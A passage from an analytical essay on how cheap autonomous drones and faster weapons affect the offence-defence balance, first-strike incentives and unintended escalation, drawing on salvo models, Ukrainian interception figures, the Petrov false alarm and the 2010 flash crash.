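where *A* is the number of attacking missiles, *D* the number of interceptors, *P* the chance that an interceptor hits, and *Q* the chance that a missile hits the ship if nothing stops it. Take *P* = 0.7, *Q* = 1 and two interceptors for each missile. Then 9 per cent of the missiles get through. With 20 missiles and 40 interceptors, the ship can expect about two hits. With 200 missiles and 400 interceptors, it can expect 18. The interception rate is the same, but the ship is much more likely to sink.

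Defensive drones may be better than missiles at filling the gaps in a defence, because they can hover near the target, coordinate their movements and perhaps deal with several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe call it "plausible but far from certain" that very large swarms will favour the defender. They assume the defender relies mainly on its own swarm, so their result applies less to a defence built around guns.

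The size of the area a defender must cover also matters. A navy might be able to surround one aircraft carrier with enough drones to stop any attack, but no state could do that for every substation in a country the size of Ukraine. Larger swarms could therefore make carriers safer and power grids more vulnerable.

### Finding the enemy

Many autonomous drones may be more useful as scouts than as weapons. Whether that helps the attacker depends on which side finds it harder to hide.

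*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) describes air warfare since the 1960s as a competition between hiding and finding. Sensors and guided missiles have become so good that an aircraft or radar the enemy finds is in serious danger. Drones have to hide like any other aircraft. They are also vulnerable to jamming, and the larger ones need trained crews and expensive support. Calcara and colleagues therefore thought drones were unlikely to shift the balance towards attack.

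Their account of air defence points to an important exception. Soldiers on the ground can hide in trenches and forests, but an air-defence crew usually has to switch on its radar to see anything, and the signal gives away its position. It may keep the radar off to survive, but then it is not defending much. Autonomous drones that search for radars therefore help an attacker in the air. On the ground, better searching is more likely to help the defender, because an attacking army has to leave cover and move. (If drones could find missile submarines at sea, the consequences would be much more serious.)

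Calcara and colleagues tested their argument on the wars in Libya in 2019–20, Syria in 2011–21 and Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. According to the summary of the evidence in defence-industry.eu's *Drone warfare*, drones were effective when skilled, well-equipped forces used them against much weaker opponents, but became less effective when the opponents brought in advanced air defences. Drones did not win wars without ground troops.

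This is good evidence against the claim that Azerbaijan's drones made attack dominant in 2020. But the study concentrates on remotely piloted drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms. These are expensive enough to justify firing a missile at them and large enough for a good radar to detect. The study includes little about two-kilogram, $500 drones, which pose a different problem for air-defence crews.

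### When the radio link fails

Drones that need no radio link can keep working when the enemy jams radio signals. That probably helps attackers more than defenders, because an attacker's drones fly away from their operators and towards the enemy's jammers. A defender can keep its operators close to its drones or connect the two by cable.

RAND, an American research institute, looked at jamming in two tabletop games between American and Russian companies, units of roughly 100 to 200 soldiers. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) adapted a commercial wargame, modifying its rules to cover remotely operated vehicles, fully autonomous vehicles, and the effects of countermeasures such as jamming. One game was a baseline, and the other added more artificial intelligence.

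The remotely operated vehicles had clear disadvantages compared with both the autonomous and the crewed ones, and opponents easily exploited them. Players used the robotic vehicles as armed scouts, and often as bait, since losing one killed nobody. The Russian side could mostly stay in place because the other side had limited means of finding it and of hitting it from a distance.

The games are weak evidence about how autonomous vehicles would perform. The researchers had to write the vehicles' abilities into the rules beforehand, and they ran only two games. Their main aim was to test whether such games could help officers and engineers design better systems. The players' behaviour is more informative. Officers with expendable vehicles may well send them ahead to make a hidden enemy open fire, which would help an attacker whether or not the vehicles were autonomous.

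### Unfamiliar ground

Unreliable software is more likely to hurt the attacker. Kallenborn points out that a vision system may recognise a tank on a sunny day but fail in fog or snow, or when a tree hides part of it. A defender can train its software on its own roads and forests, but an army cannot collect pictures of every place it might invade. The defender can also alter its surroundings to confuse the attacker's software, much as researchers have fooled self-driving cars by putting stickers on a stop sign. It has far more time to prepare decoys than the attacker has to learn to recognise them.

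Kallenborn's example is Russia's Uran-9, an uncrewed combat vehicle that performed badly in Syria. It struggled to spot enemies more than two kilometres away, and its weapons did not work while it was moving. Its remote control also had a much shorter range than expected, which is an argument for more autonomy. The Uran-9's failures suggest that robots do badly in unfamiliar places, but they are weaker evidence that autonomous software does.

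Mistakes harm the defender more, though, because its weapons operate among its own soldiers and civilians. It therefore has good reason to restrict them tightly, while an attacker that doesn't care whom it kills can accept many more errors. The attacker may not need very good software either, if its targets are refineries and power stations that appear in satellite pictures and cannot move. Unreliable weapons are thus much less of an obstacle to attacking a city than to attacking hidden tanks.

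### Drones and interceptors over Ukraine

Russia's air campaign against Ukraine is the largest test so far of cheap drones against cheap interceptors. Attack and defence have each had the advantage at different times.

The share of attacks that Ukraine stopped fell during 2025. Kossov (2026), in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*, reports that it then rose from 80.2 per cent in December 2025 to 90 per cent in March 2026. As in Hughes's model, the drones that get through matter more than those that are stopped. Out of every 1,000 drones, about 200 would have got through in December and 100 in March, so a rise of about 10 percentage points in the interception rate roughly halved the proportion getting through.

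Interceptor drones were a large part of this recovery. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) found in *A war of drones* that interceptors flew nearly 55 per cent more missions in March than in February. Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week of May. Ukraine shot them down at a high rate, and Russian launches then fell noticeably.

Russia responded with jet-powered drones, which are much faster than propeller-driven drones and harder to intercept. It launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the gap between launches and interceptions widened again. An analyst who judged the balance in May would have been wrong by July. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, warned that such forecasts often fail, partly because armies discover new tactics by trial and error.

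Ukraine has since partly caught up. It shot down a record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones, according to a report at the end of September (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones*, 2026), and 77% in a week in late November (Vivdych, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, 2026). For ballistic missiles, The New Voice of Ukraine (2026) reported a far lower rate in *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months*.

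| Period | Russian weapons | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Mostly propeller drones | 80% |
| March 2026 | Mostly propeller drones | 90% |
| Late September 2026 | Jet drones | 84% |
| One week in late November 2026 | Jet drones | 77% |
| One week in late November 2026 | Other drones | 91% |
| September–November 2026 | Ballistic and hypersonic missiles | 8% |

These are Ukrainian figures, and they include decoys and drones that Ukraine jammed, but the differences between weapons are still large. In the November week, Ukraine failed to shoot down 255 jet drones and failed to stop roughly 70 others, so jets made up nearly four-fifths of the drones that got past. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, later put the interception rate for jets at 80 per cent. He called the remaining 20 per cent "a bloody awful situation for us" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down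 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

The pattern fits the view that large numbers of cheap weapons do not favour one side for long. It does not cleanly test Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory, because both sides changed their weapons as well as buying more of them. An 80 or 90 per cent interception rate also does not mean that the defence is winning. If Russia launches twice as many drones and the interception rate stays the same, twice as many will get through, and a few hits may be enough to disable a power station.

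### Which of these drones were autonomous

Very few of the weapons in these figures chose their own targets. Most Shahed drones fly to coordinates that people set before launch. Some newer ones carry a camera and a radio link so that an operator can steer them, and a small number may be able to select targets themselves. Ballistic missiles don't choose their targets either. Their interception rate is low because they travel fast and Ukraine is short of weapons that can stop them, not because machines are making fast decisions.

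People also control most of Ukraine's interceptor drones. A pilot typically steers the drone towards the target using radar information and a camera. On some models, software takes over for the last few hundred metres once the pilot has picked the target, and the Pentagon would call those models semi-autonomous. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) warned in October that problems with Starlink, the satellite internet service, threatened Ukraine's progress against jets. A defence that depends on communications can also benefit from autonomy, although attackers usually face more jamming.

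Jet drones may give Ukraine a reason to automate further, because they leave an interceptor less time to reach its target and its pilot less time to correct a mistake. Letting software choose among incoming drones would save some time, and would carry fairly little risk to civilians high above an empty field. But it would not help if the interceptor is too slow to catch the drone.

### The front line

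Drones have so far done more to stop ground attacks than to help them succeed. Small drones watch the front in Ukraine almost constantly and attack vehicles and soldiers many kilometres behind it, so neither army can easily gather enough troops in one place to break through. In 2025 Russia took between 4,300 and 5,600 square kilometres, depending on who measured it, which is less than 1 per cent of Ukraine. British and Ukrainian estimates put Russia's losses that year at about 400,000 killed and wounded.

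This also hurts defenders, because they need food, ammunition and fresh soldiers. *Ukraine's drone war is also being waged on the ground*, a press report from November 2025, describes Ukrainian troops in bunkers steering small ground vehicles that carry supplies forward and bring back the wounded. An attacker that cut those supply routes could force a position to surrender without storming it. Russia has made some of its gains by attacking supply lines with drones and then sending in small groups of infantry.

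Drones only partly explain the slow advance. Mines, artillery and trenches also protect the defenders, and armies in earlier wars fought to a stalemate without drones. Human pilots flew nearly all the small drones.

Autonomy could shift this balance either way. If one pilot could supervise twenty drones, a thinly manned trench line would become much harder to cross. The same software could let an attacker send hundreds of drones at one short stretch of the line to hunt for the defenders' pilots and supply vehicles, without a person having to locate those targets first. Ukraine's experience with piloted drones suggests that the defender would benefit more while both armies are dug in, but an attacker that adopted the software several months earlier might break through before the defender could copy it.

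## Why fast weapons can reward striking first

Cheap interceptors help a defender withstand months of air raids, but not if the enemy destroys them in storage at the start of the war. So the side that would do better in a long war may still have a lot to fear from the first few hours. This matters most in a crisis, when neither government has decided to go to war and each is watching the other's forces for signs that the other has.

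A government *pre-empts* when it attacks because it believes an enemy attack is imminent. It wages *preventive war* when it fears a shift in power that may be years away. Fast weapons mainly affect pre-emption, since a government considering preventive war has time to deliberate.

### Reciprocal fear

Thomas Schelling explained the danger with a story about a burglar. A homeowner hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who is also armed. The burglar would rather leave, and the homeowner would gladly let him. But the burglar may think the homeowner is about to shoot, and so shoot first. The homeowner can foresee this, which gives him a reason to shoot even sooner.

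Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two governments that reason correctly could end up in the same position. He considered a possible "multiplier" effect, in which a small initial chance of attack grows because each side also fears that the other will attack out of fear.

The following model is much simpler than Schelling's, and its numbers are only illustrative. Two states in a crisis each either wait or strike. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of them.

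| | Enemy waits | Enemy strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **State waits** | 1 | 0 |
| **State strikes** | *a* | *s* |

Each side values peace at 1, striking an unready enemy at *a*, and being struck while it waits at 0. If both strike at once, each gets *s*. The *first-strike advantage*, the gain from attacking first compared with letting the enemy do so, is therefore *a*.

Let *f* be the chance that the enemy is about to attack. Waiting is worth 1 − *f* on average, and striking is worth *a*(1 − *f*) + *sf*. Striking is better when

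*f* > (1 − *a*) / (1 − *a* + *s*)

With *a* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.2, a state should strike only if it thinks an enemy attack is more likely than not. If *a* rises to 0.95, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Peace is still the best outcome for both states, but a modest suspicion is now enough to start a war. This is *first-strike instability*, in which each side is tempted to attack in a crisis because it fears the other will.

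As long as *a* is below 1, a state that is certain its enemy will wait should wait too, as in the stag hunt over deploying autonomous weapons. But a small doubt can grow into a reason to attack. Suppose a government will strike first if it puts the chance of being attacked above 20 per cent. It sees a 15 per cent chance that its rival wants war regardless, so it waits. Then it considers that a peaceful rival might also attack out of fear, and puts the chance of that at 10 per cent. The total is now 15 per cent plus a tenth of the remaining 85, or 23.5 per cent, so the government strikes. A rival that can follow this reasoning will expect the attack and try to strike first. With a threshold of 50 per cent, both governments would have waited despite the same suspicions.

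Secure retaliation changes the result far more than goodwill could. If the victim can still destroy the attacker's cities, *a* might be 0.1 and *s* 0.05. A government would then have to be about 95 per cent certain of being attacked before striking first made sense, and even then it would gain very little.

### Faster attacks and faster replies

Speed can push *a* in either direction. A fast attack may disarm the enemy before it can respond, while a fast reply may get the enemy's weapons away before the attack destroys them. Imagine a state with 100 missile launchers:

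| Launchers destroyed per minute | Minutes before the victim fires | Launchers left to fire |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 25 |
| 8 | 15 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 75 |
| 8 | 5 | 60 |

If only the attacker speeds up, the victim can no longer fire back, whereas before it could make a weakened reply. If both speed up, the victim is left with more launchers than when both were slow, so a race for speed could in principle make striking first less attractive. The outcome may depend on small differences, just as one extra interceptor per ship could defeat the missile salvos. A government is unlikely to know its own numbers this precisely.

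The faster reply saves ten minutes, but partly by cutting the time to check whether the attack is real.

### What a few minutes buy

Suppose that 1 per cent of crises involve a real attack, and that a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other crises. In 10,000 crises there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give 99 false alarms in the 9,900 crises without an attack. The chance that an alarm signals a real attack is therefore only 50 per cent, even though the system is right 99 per cent of the time.

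If the operators have time for a second check, equally accurate and independent of the first, it will correctly give the all-clear for 98 of the 99 false alarms and wrongly give it for about one of the 99 attacks. After an all-clear, the chance that an attack is under way is 1 per cent.

In the earlier model, a probability of 50 per cent is enough to make a state strike if *a* is 0.95, and is exactly at the threshold if *a* is 0.8. One per cent is far too low in either case. A few minutes of checking can therefore determine whether the state strikes, provided it has the means to check and does not expect to lose its forces while it does so.

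Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, faced this problem on 26 September 1983. He was the watch officer for Oko, a satellite system for detecting missile launches, when it reported five American missiles with the highest level of confidence. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether an attack had begun. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, he put the odds at 50/50, the same as in the calculation, and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

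Petrov spoke of a funny feeling in his gut, but he also reasoned that the United States, which had about a thousand land-based missiles, would be unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five. This reasoning gave him a second check that needed no equipment. If only one real attack in a hundred would look that small, while false alarms usually do, the small number of missiles was about as good evidence of a false alarm as the all-clear in the example.

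Petrov controlled no missiles, and his superiors had other sources of information, so nobody can say how close the false alarm came to causing a war. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war "could have easily resulted" if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may be too strong, but if he had reported an attack, Soviet leaders would have had only a few minutes to find the mistake he suspected.

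Other false alarms had equally ordinary causes. Altmann and Sauer mention training tapes that someone accidentally fed into a warning system. People caught the mistakes because bombers took hours to arrive and ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes, and because Moscow and Washington had a hotline after 1963. A swarm already close to its target might leave only seconds to catch a mistake.

### Checks that are not independent

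The all-clear is so valuable only because the two checks fail for different reasons. A second computer using the same sensor data would add little, because the same clouds could fool both. If half of all false alarms had a cause that also fooled the second sensor, an alarm that both sensors confirmed would mean roughly a 66 per cent chance of attack, instead of 99 per cent.

The Soviet Union had a slower version of this problem in the same years. The KGB's computer program VRYAN compared Soviet and American strength and was supposed to show leaders when they needed to strike pre-emptively. Soviet leaders already believed that the United States was seeking the ability to win a first strike, and intelligence officers tended to send reports that agreed with them. The program's results then strengthened that belief. In November 1983, Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some forces because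 it feared that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for a real attack.

The accuracy figure is also doubtful. Nobody has a collection of real nuclear attacks to train or test a warning system on, so engineers have to use simulations. They can measure how often the system raises a false alarm in peacetime, but they can't know in advance whether it would recognise an attack or how it would behave in a serious crisis. Years without incident may make leaders trust it more than they should.

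Display design is part of the remedy. Petrov's screen displayed a missile strike warning, although the satellites had only measured a flash. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green suggest that displaying "flash" instead would make people less likely to trust the machine too much. The operator would also have one more step to work through before warning anyone.

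A state that fears attack may prefer an alarm that misses fewer attacks, even if it gives more false alarms. Suppose the state adjusts its system to catch 99.9 per cent of attacks, and the system now goes off in 5 per cent of harmless crises. The chance that an alarm signals a real attack falls to about 17 per cent, and false alarms become five times as common. If the state puts its forces on alert each time, its rival may notice and make its own alarm more sensitive. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green cite 2018 research which found that Chinese officials worried more about missing an attack than about a false alarm, while American officials had the opposite concern. China then had a small arsenal, and its officials considered its early warning poor, so it had more to lose by missing an attack.

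Automation can also give leaders more time to decide. If a missile arrives ten minutes after launch and analysts need four minutes to recognise it, leaders have six minutes left. Software that recognised it in one minute would leave them nine. Horowitz thinks this could allow more careful thought and reduce the pressure to launch in response to a false warning. That seems right for a government that wants to wait, but one that already expects an attack could instead launch three minutes sooner.

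### Casualties, cost and swarms

The false-alarm problem concerns states that would rather not fight. Altmann and Sauer argue that autonomous weapons would also make planned surprise attacks more tempting, because they combine three advantages. An attacker risks fewer of its own soldiers, which makes attacking politically easier, especially in a democracy. The weapons can be cheap and disposable. A swarm is also hard to stop, since it comes from many directions at once and keeps going after losses. Altmann and Sauer concede that none of these advantages is radically new on its own, and that a weapon being cheap doesn't by itself make anyone use it.

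Only the swarm clearly favours striking first. Saving money and soldiers makes fighting more attractive whoever begins, so in the model it raises both *a* and *s*. If *a* rises from 0.8 to 0.85 and *s* from 0.2 to 0.25, the threshold drops from 50 to 37.5 per cent. But a state that loses only machines in a surprise attack has also lost less by waiting. If waiting while the enemy strikes is worth 0.05 instead of 0, the threshold goes back up to about 43 per cent. Altmann and Sauer leave out this effect, which would be small if the swarm's next target were a city.

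Swarms are also limited in what they could destroy. The small drones they describe carry payloads of at most a few hundred grams, which would not break open a missile silo. The targets they have in mind are antennas, sensors and air intakes, or political and military leaders. Such attacks could still matter a great deal, because a state that cannot see or give orders takes longer to reply. In the launcher example, where five launchers are lost each minute, adding ten minutes of confusion to a five-minute reply cuts the number left to fire from 75 to 25.

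Altmann and Sauer add that the possibility of such an attack would make nuclear rivals more nervous, even if the attacker had little confidence that it would work. A government cannot easily tell how confident its enemy is. Altmann and Sauer also worry about two swarms operating close together in a crisis. Each swarm's software would have to react to signs of attack in a fraction of a second, and it might mistake a glint of sunlight for an attack and fire back.

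### Losing quickly

GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, the notice of a talk based on Horowitz's 2019 article, lists the two features of autonomous weapons that he thought mattered most for stability. They can speed up operations, and they may reduce people's control over choices on the battlefield. At a seminar described in NTI's *Risky Business*, he pointed out that fighting at machine speed may let a country win sooner but may also make it lose sooner.

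The second possibility is the dangerous one for nuclear states. A government whose army is collapsing within days may fear that it will soon lose its command posts too, and that it must use its nuclear weapons while it can still give the order. Well before any war, the same fear could lead it to put missiles on higher alert, let field commanders launch without asking, or adopt a doctrine of pre-emption. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz et al.) treats all of these as plausible reactions. Each would be meant to ensure that the government could respond to an attack, but would also give the other side more reason to strike early.

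Horowitz's 2026 article discusses the counter-arguments at greater length. Nuclear states already plan for losing a conventional war, so a fast defeat would not take them entirely by surprise. It also would not necessarily remove their ability to retaliate. He makes an exception for states that run nuclear and conventional forces through the same command systems. In those states, an attack meant to blind the army could also blind the nuclear forces, and the victim would have trouble telling whether the attacker intended that.

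Cheap autonomous weapons might calm some rivalries by narrowing the gap between strong and weak armies, which would leave weaker nuclear states with less need to threaten nuclear use. The 2019 paper raises this possibility, and Ukraine's defence against a much larger country makes it slightly more plausible.

### Doubt about one's own second strike

Horowitz's main claim is that the less a government trusts its ability to retaliate after an attack, the more it will want machines that warn, decide or launch faster, even if they are unreliable. A state that might lose all its means of retaliation in twenty minutes has a much stronger reason to accept false alarms and accidents than a state whose well-hidden submarines would let it retaliate a week later, even if it missed the first sign of an attack.

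When an enemy gets better at finding a state's missiles, that state may respond by adopting quicker and less careful ways of launching them. The enemy is then at greater risk from a mistaken launch than it was before it improved its sensors.

Horowitz expects the temptation to be strongest for countries such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan. He also connects Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear bombers and submarines with its weakness in conventional forces. The United States, by contrast, chose to keep a crew in its new B-21 bomber for nuclear missions, and the general in charge of the bomber force said in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop".

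These examples fit the theory but don't test it well. The United States has secure submarines, but it also has elected leaders, rich armed forces and officers who trust their crews. Horowitz shares Robert Work's view that autocrats may like automation, and Russia and North Korea are both autocracies. A better test would be an autocracy with a very secure arsenal or a democracy with a vulnerable one. Horowitz calls it an empirical question that the coming years should help answer.

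He adds that the danger changes over time. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and only later trust it about as much as it deserves. The first stage is the most dangerous in a crisis, because the value of *a* in the model is whatever leaders believe it to be. A government that overrates its new drones may think it can disarm an enemy when it can't.

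### Can drones find missile submarines?

If drones could find and sink missile submarines, the most secure nuclear forces would no longer be secure, and the 95 per cent threshold would fall. An attacker would first have to detect something underwater, then establish that it is a missile submarine, keep track of it, send its position to a ship or aircraft with a weapon, and get the weapon there before the submarine escapes. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green think this can take hours or days for a single submarine.

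An attacker must succeed at all five steps to sink a submarine. If each step works 90 per cent of the time, the attacker sinks a given submarine 59 per cent of the time. The chance of sinking all of them is only 12 per cent if four are at sea, and 1.5 per cent if eight are. One survivor may be enough to destroy several cities. Britain is much more exposed, because it may have only one submarine on patrol. These figures assume that attempts against different submarines succeed or fail independently, but a method that worked against one might well work against its sister ships.

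The searcher would also need many underwater drones. If each could hear a submarine five kilometres away, it would take nearly 13,000 to cover a million square kilometres, a small part of the Atlantic. The navy would need more to replace those returning to base when their batteries run down. Gliders that draw energy from differences in water temperature last far longer, but they are too slow to follow a submarine. Radio hardly works under water, and sound carries little data over long distances, so a drone that hears something may have to pass the message through a relay at the surface, where the enemy can jam it.

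Finding submarines takes fewer sensors in narrow waters. British submarines have to pass north or south of Ireland to reach the deep ocean, and Chinese submarines must get past the islands off China's coast to threaten the whole United States. But China also has land-based missiles that can reach the same targets, and both countries could jam the search drones, lure them away with decoys or destroy them.

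The case against transparent oceans is convincing for now, but it depends on limits that could change. Horowitz says the risk would grow if artificial intelligence and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. To show how much experts disagree, he cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected machines to need about 45 years to do mathematical research, which they are already doing. Such progress could help a great deal with picking a faint submarine noise out of a recording. It helps much less with batteries or with how far sound travels through seawater, which are the harder limits in the 2019 paper.

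Missile launchers on lorries are probably easier to find. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* discusses a proposal for tracking them with satellites that pass every 24 minutes, combined with other sensors. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can go 16 kilometres between passes, so its recorded position may be badly out of date before anyone fires. Drones circling overhead would remove most of that delay if they could survive there. An attacker would still need to follow every launcher at once, across a large country, while the enemy was trying to hide them, and a single missed launcher could destroy one of the attacker's cities. But governments may fear such tracking long before it works. A state that believes its launchers are visible may raise their alert level or delegate the power to fire them.

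### Ukraine's raid on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used cheap drones to destroy nuclear-capable Russian bombers. Its security service had smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in wooden cabins on the backs of lorries. The lorries stopped near several air bases, the cabin roofs opened, and the drones flew out to attack bombers parked outside. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit, of which about 10 were destroyed. The aircraft included Tu-95s, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles.

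The attack succeeded through surprise and depended very little on machine speed. People controlled most of it. Ukraine said that each drone had its own operator, who steered it over Russia's mobile-phone network. According to the security service, if a drone lost its signal, software could take over and finish the flight along a planned route. People had chosen the bases and the types of aircraft months earlier, and the operation took about a year and a half to prepare.

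More autonomy would remove some of the raid's weak points. Russia could have stopped many of the drones by switching off the phone network around its bases, and Ukraine needed an operator for each drone. Drones that recognised bombers by themselves would need neither the network nor the operators, though people would still have to drive the lorries.

Russia could retaliate with nuclear weapons almost as well after the raid as before it, because it keeps most of its long-range nuclear warheads on land-based missiles and submarines. It did not do so. Russia was already using the bombers against Ukraine in a war that had lasted years, so the raid was neither pre-emptive nor an attempt at a nuclear first strike. The raid does add credibility to one of Altmann and Sauer's 2017 warnings, that small drones could attack the systems that deliver nuclear weapons. A state that relied mainly on bombers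 would have good reason to worry, but it could protect them fairly cheaply with concrete shelters, like those Egypt built after 1967.

### How rarely states pre-empt

The main objection to this argument is that pre-emptive wars have been rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter looked at 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and counted only three as pre-emptive: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. If reciprocal fear were as powerful as the model implies, there should be many more.

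Part of the explanation is that whoever attacks first gets the blame. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's chief of staff wanted to strike before Egypt and Syria did. Golda Meir, the prime minister, refused, largely because she thought Israel would lose American support. In the model, such political losses lower *a*. A strike worth 0.95 in military terms might be worth only 0.6 if allies withdrew their support, and with *s* = 0.2 that raises the threshold from 20 to 67 per cent. Better weapons change only the military part of *a*.

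Reiter (2025) gives a broader reason for optimism in *Untied Hands*. He argues that crises almost never turn into inadvertent wars because states prefer to keep the freedom to back down. Theorists often say the opposite, that states give up this freedom to make their threats believable. Horowitz applies Reiter's idea to automation, arguing that leaders who want to control escalation will be slow to give a machine the power to start it.

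First-strike advantages can still do harm even though pre-emption is rare. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a page of course notes, agrees that these advantages seldom outweigh the costs of war, but adds that smaller ones can contribute to other types of war by leaving less room for a bargain. Suppose two states dispute a province worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and war would cost each of them 20. Each expects 30 from fighting, so each will accept any division that gives it at least 30. If attacking first raises the chance of winning to 60 per cent, each will insist on at least 40, and the range of acceptable deals shrinks by half. If drones also cut the cost of war to 10, each will insist on at least 50, and only an equal split will be acceptable to both.

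Preventive wars can use the same weapons. On 13 June 2025, twelve days after the raid on the bombers, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme and military leaders. By Israeli accounts, agents had smuggled drones into Iran beforehand and used them against missile launchers near Tehran as the attack began. Israel called the operation pre-emptive, but "preventive" seems the better word because the main reason it gave was Iran's progress towards a bomb. Reiter's count would probably exclude it for that reason, though the drones still made the first strike more effective.

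Whether machine speed weakens Reiter's finding depends on who makes the decision. If leaders still have to order the opening attack, his reasons for restraint apply about as well as before, because allies would be no more forgiving of an attack made with faster weapons. His reasons apply less well if a government has already set its forces to reply automatically. A captain who switches a ship's gun to automatic doesn't think of this as giving up a choice, and a government may not realise that it has given one up until after a false alarm.

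The historical record also contains hardly any decisions made in minutes. Israel's cabinet debated for about two weeks in 1967 after Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran, and China's leaders argued for much of October 1950. The nuclear record is short too. No country has launched a pre-emptive nuclear attack in the roughly 77 years since a second country acquired nuclear weapons, but by the usual statistical standard that is compatible with any annual risk up to nearly 4 per cent. Reiter's evidence is a good reason to doubt that faster weapons will make leaders rush into war, but it can't rule out an annual risk that would be intolerable over a century.

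## How automated forces could escalate without anyone deciding to

Every pre-emptive war on Reiter's short list began because a government ordered an attack. In *unintended escalation*, a conflict grows wider or more violent without any leader deciding it should. Leaders still make choices that allow it, such as sending armed drones close to a rival's and letting them return fire without human approval. But neither government has to want or expect a war, so the political consequences that make leaders reluctant to strike first do nothing to prevent the first shots.

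### Two swarms at close range

The meeting of two swarms that worries Altmann and Sauer is an example. Spelled out, it has roughly five steps:

1. Two governments each send a swarm into the same area, to watch the other side or to show resolve.
2. The software on one drone mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or a sudden turn for the start of an attack.
3. Its swarm fires within a fraction of a second, because drones that wait may not survive to fire at all.
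4. The other swarm detects the shots and answers by its own rule, and the first swarm answers that.
5. Commanders on both sides find out afterwards.

Only the second step involves a mistake. By the fourth step the attack is real, so a double check that can expose a false alarm would confirm the attack. Afterwards each side will have records showing that the other fired first, although only one side's records will be correct.

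Even very rare false alarms can be frequent across large swarms. If every drone in two 500-drone swarms flies ten hours a day, the swarms together fly 10,000 hours a day. Software that raises one false alarm per 10,000 hours, or more than a year of continuous flight by a single drone, would then raise one a day on average.

Most false alarms might end after a shot or two, depending on how many shots each shot provokes. Suppose each shot from the first swarm draws an average of *n* shots from the second, and each shot from the second draws an average of *m* from the first. The exchange dies out if *mn* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, much as in Richardson's model of arms races. If *m* and *n* are both 0.8, one mistaken shot leads to about five shots in all. If both are 1.2 and each return shot takes a quarter of a second, the two swarms fire about 225 shots in total in the first five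 seconds.

### Why neither side can test it beforehand

A government can estimate *m* fairly well by testing its own software, but *n* depends on the rival's software, which the rival will keep secret from both the government and treaty inspectors. The government can practise against its best guess at the rival's rules, but that guess is most likely to be wrong in the unusual situations that cause trouble.

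A harmless example of this kind of escalation occurred on Amazon in 2011, when two booksellers' pricing software raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. One seller's program set its price just below the other's, while the other's set its price about 27 per cent above the first's. Either rule was reasonable alone, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent a round. Either seller could have tested its program for years against ordinary competitors without seeing this happen.

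Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, gives two more reasons why testing won't solve the problem. First, a more adaptable weapon would easily defeat a perfectly predictable one, so armies have a reason to keep their weapons somewhat unpredictable. Second, lessons from a clash between two systems may not apply to the next versions.

A state could still learn something by flying a drone at its rival's swarm and recording the reaction. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, calls this collecting "stimulative intelligence". Such a probe is the closest thing to a joint test with the rival, but it could set off the exchange the state wants to understand.

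### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known case of programs reacting to each other at high speed is the "flash crash", in which American share prices fell steeply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. According to the official timeline, reproduced in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual-fund company started an automated program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

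This rule makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding large positions. In about 15 seconds they traded 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the official figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. They were largely passing the same contracts around, but the selling program counted these trades as volume and sold faster. If trading rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, a 9 per cent rule raises sales from 900 a minute to 4,500, even if nobody new wants to buy.

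Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern while prices fell, so the fall did not require a malfunction. These traders and the slower short-term traders never held a combined net position of more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

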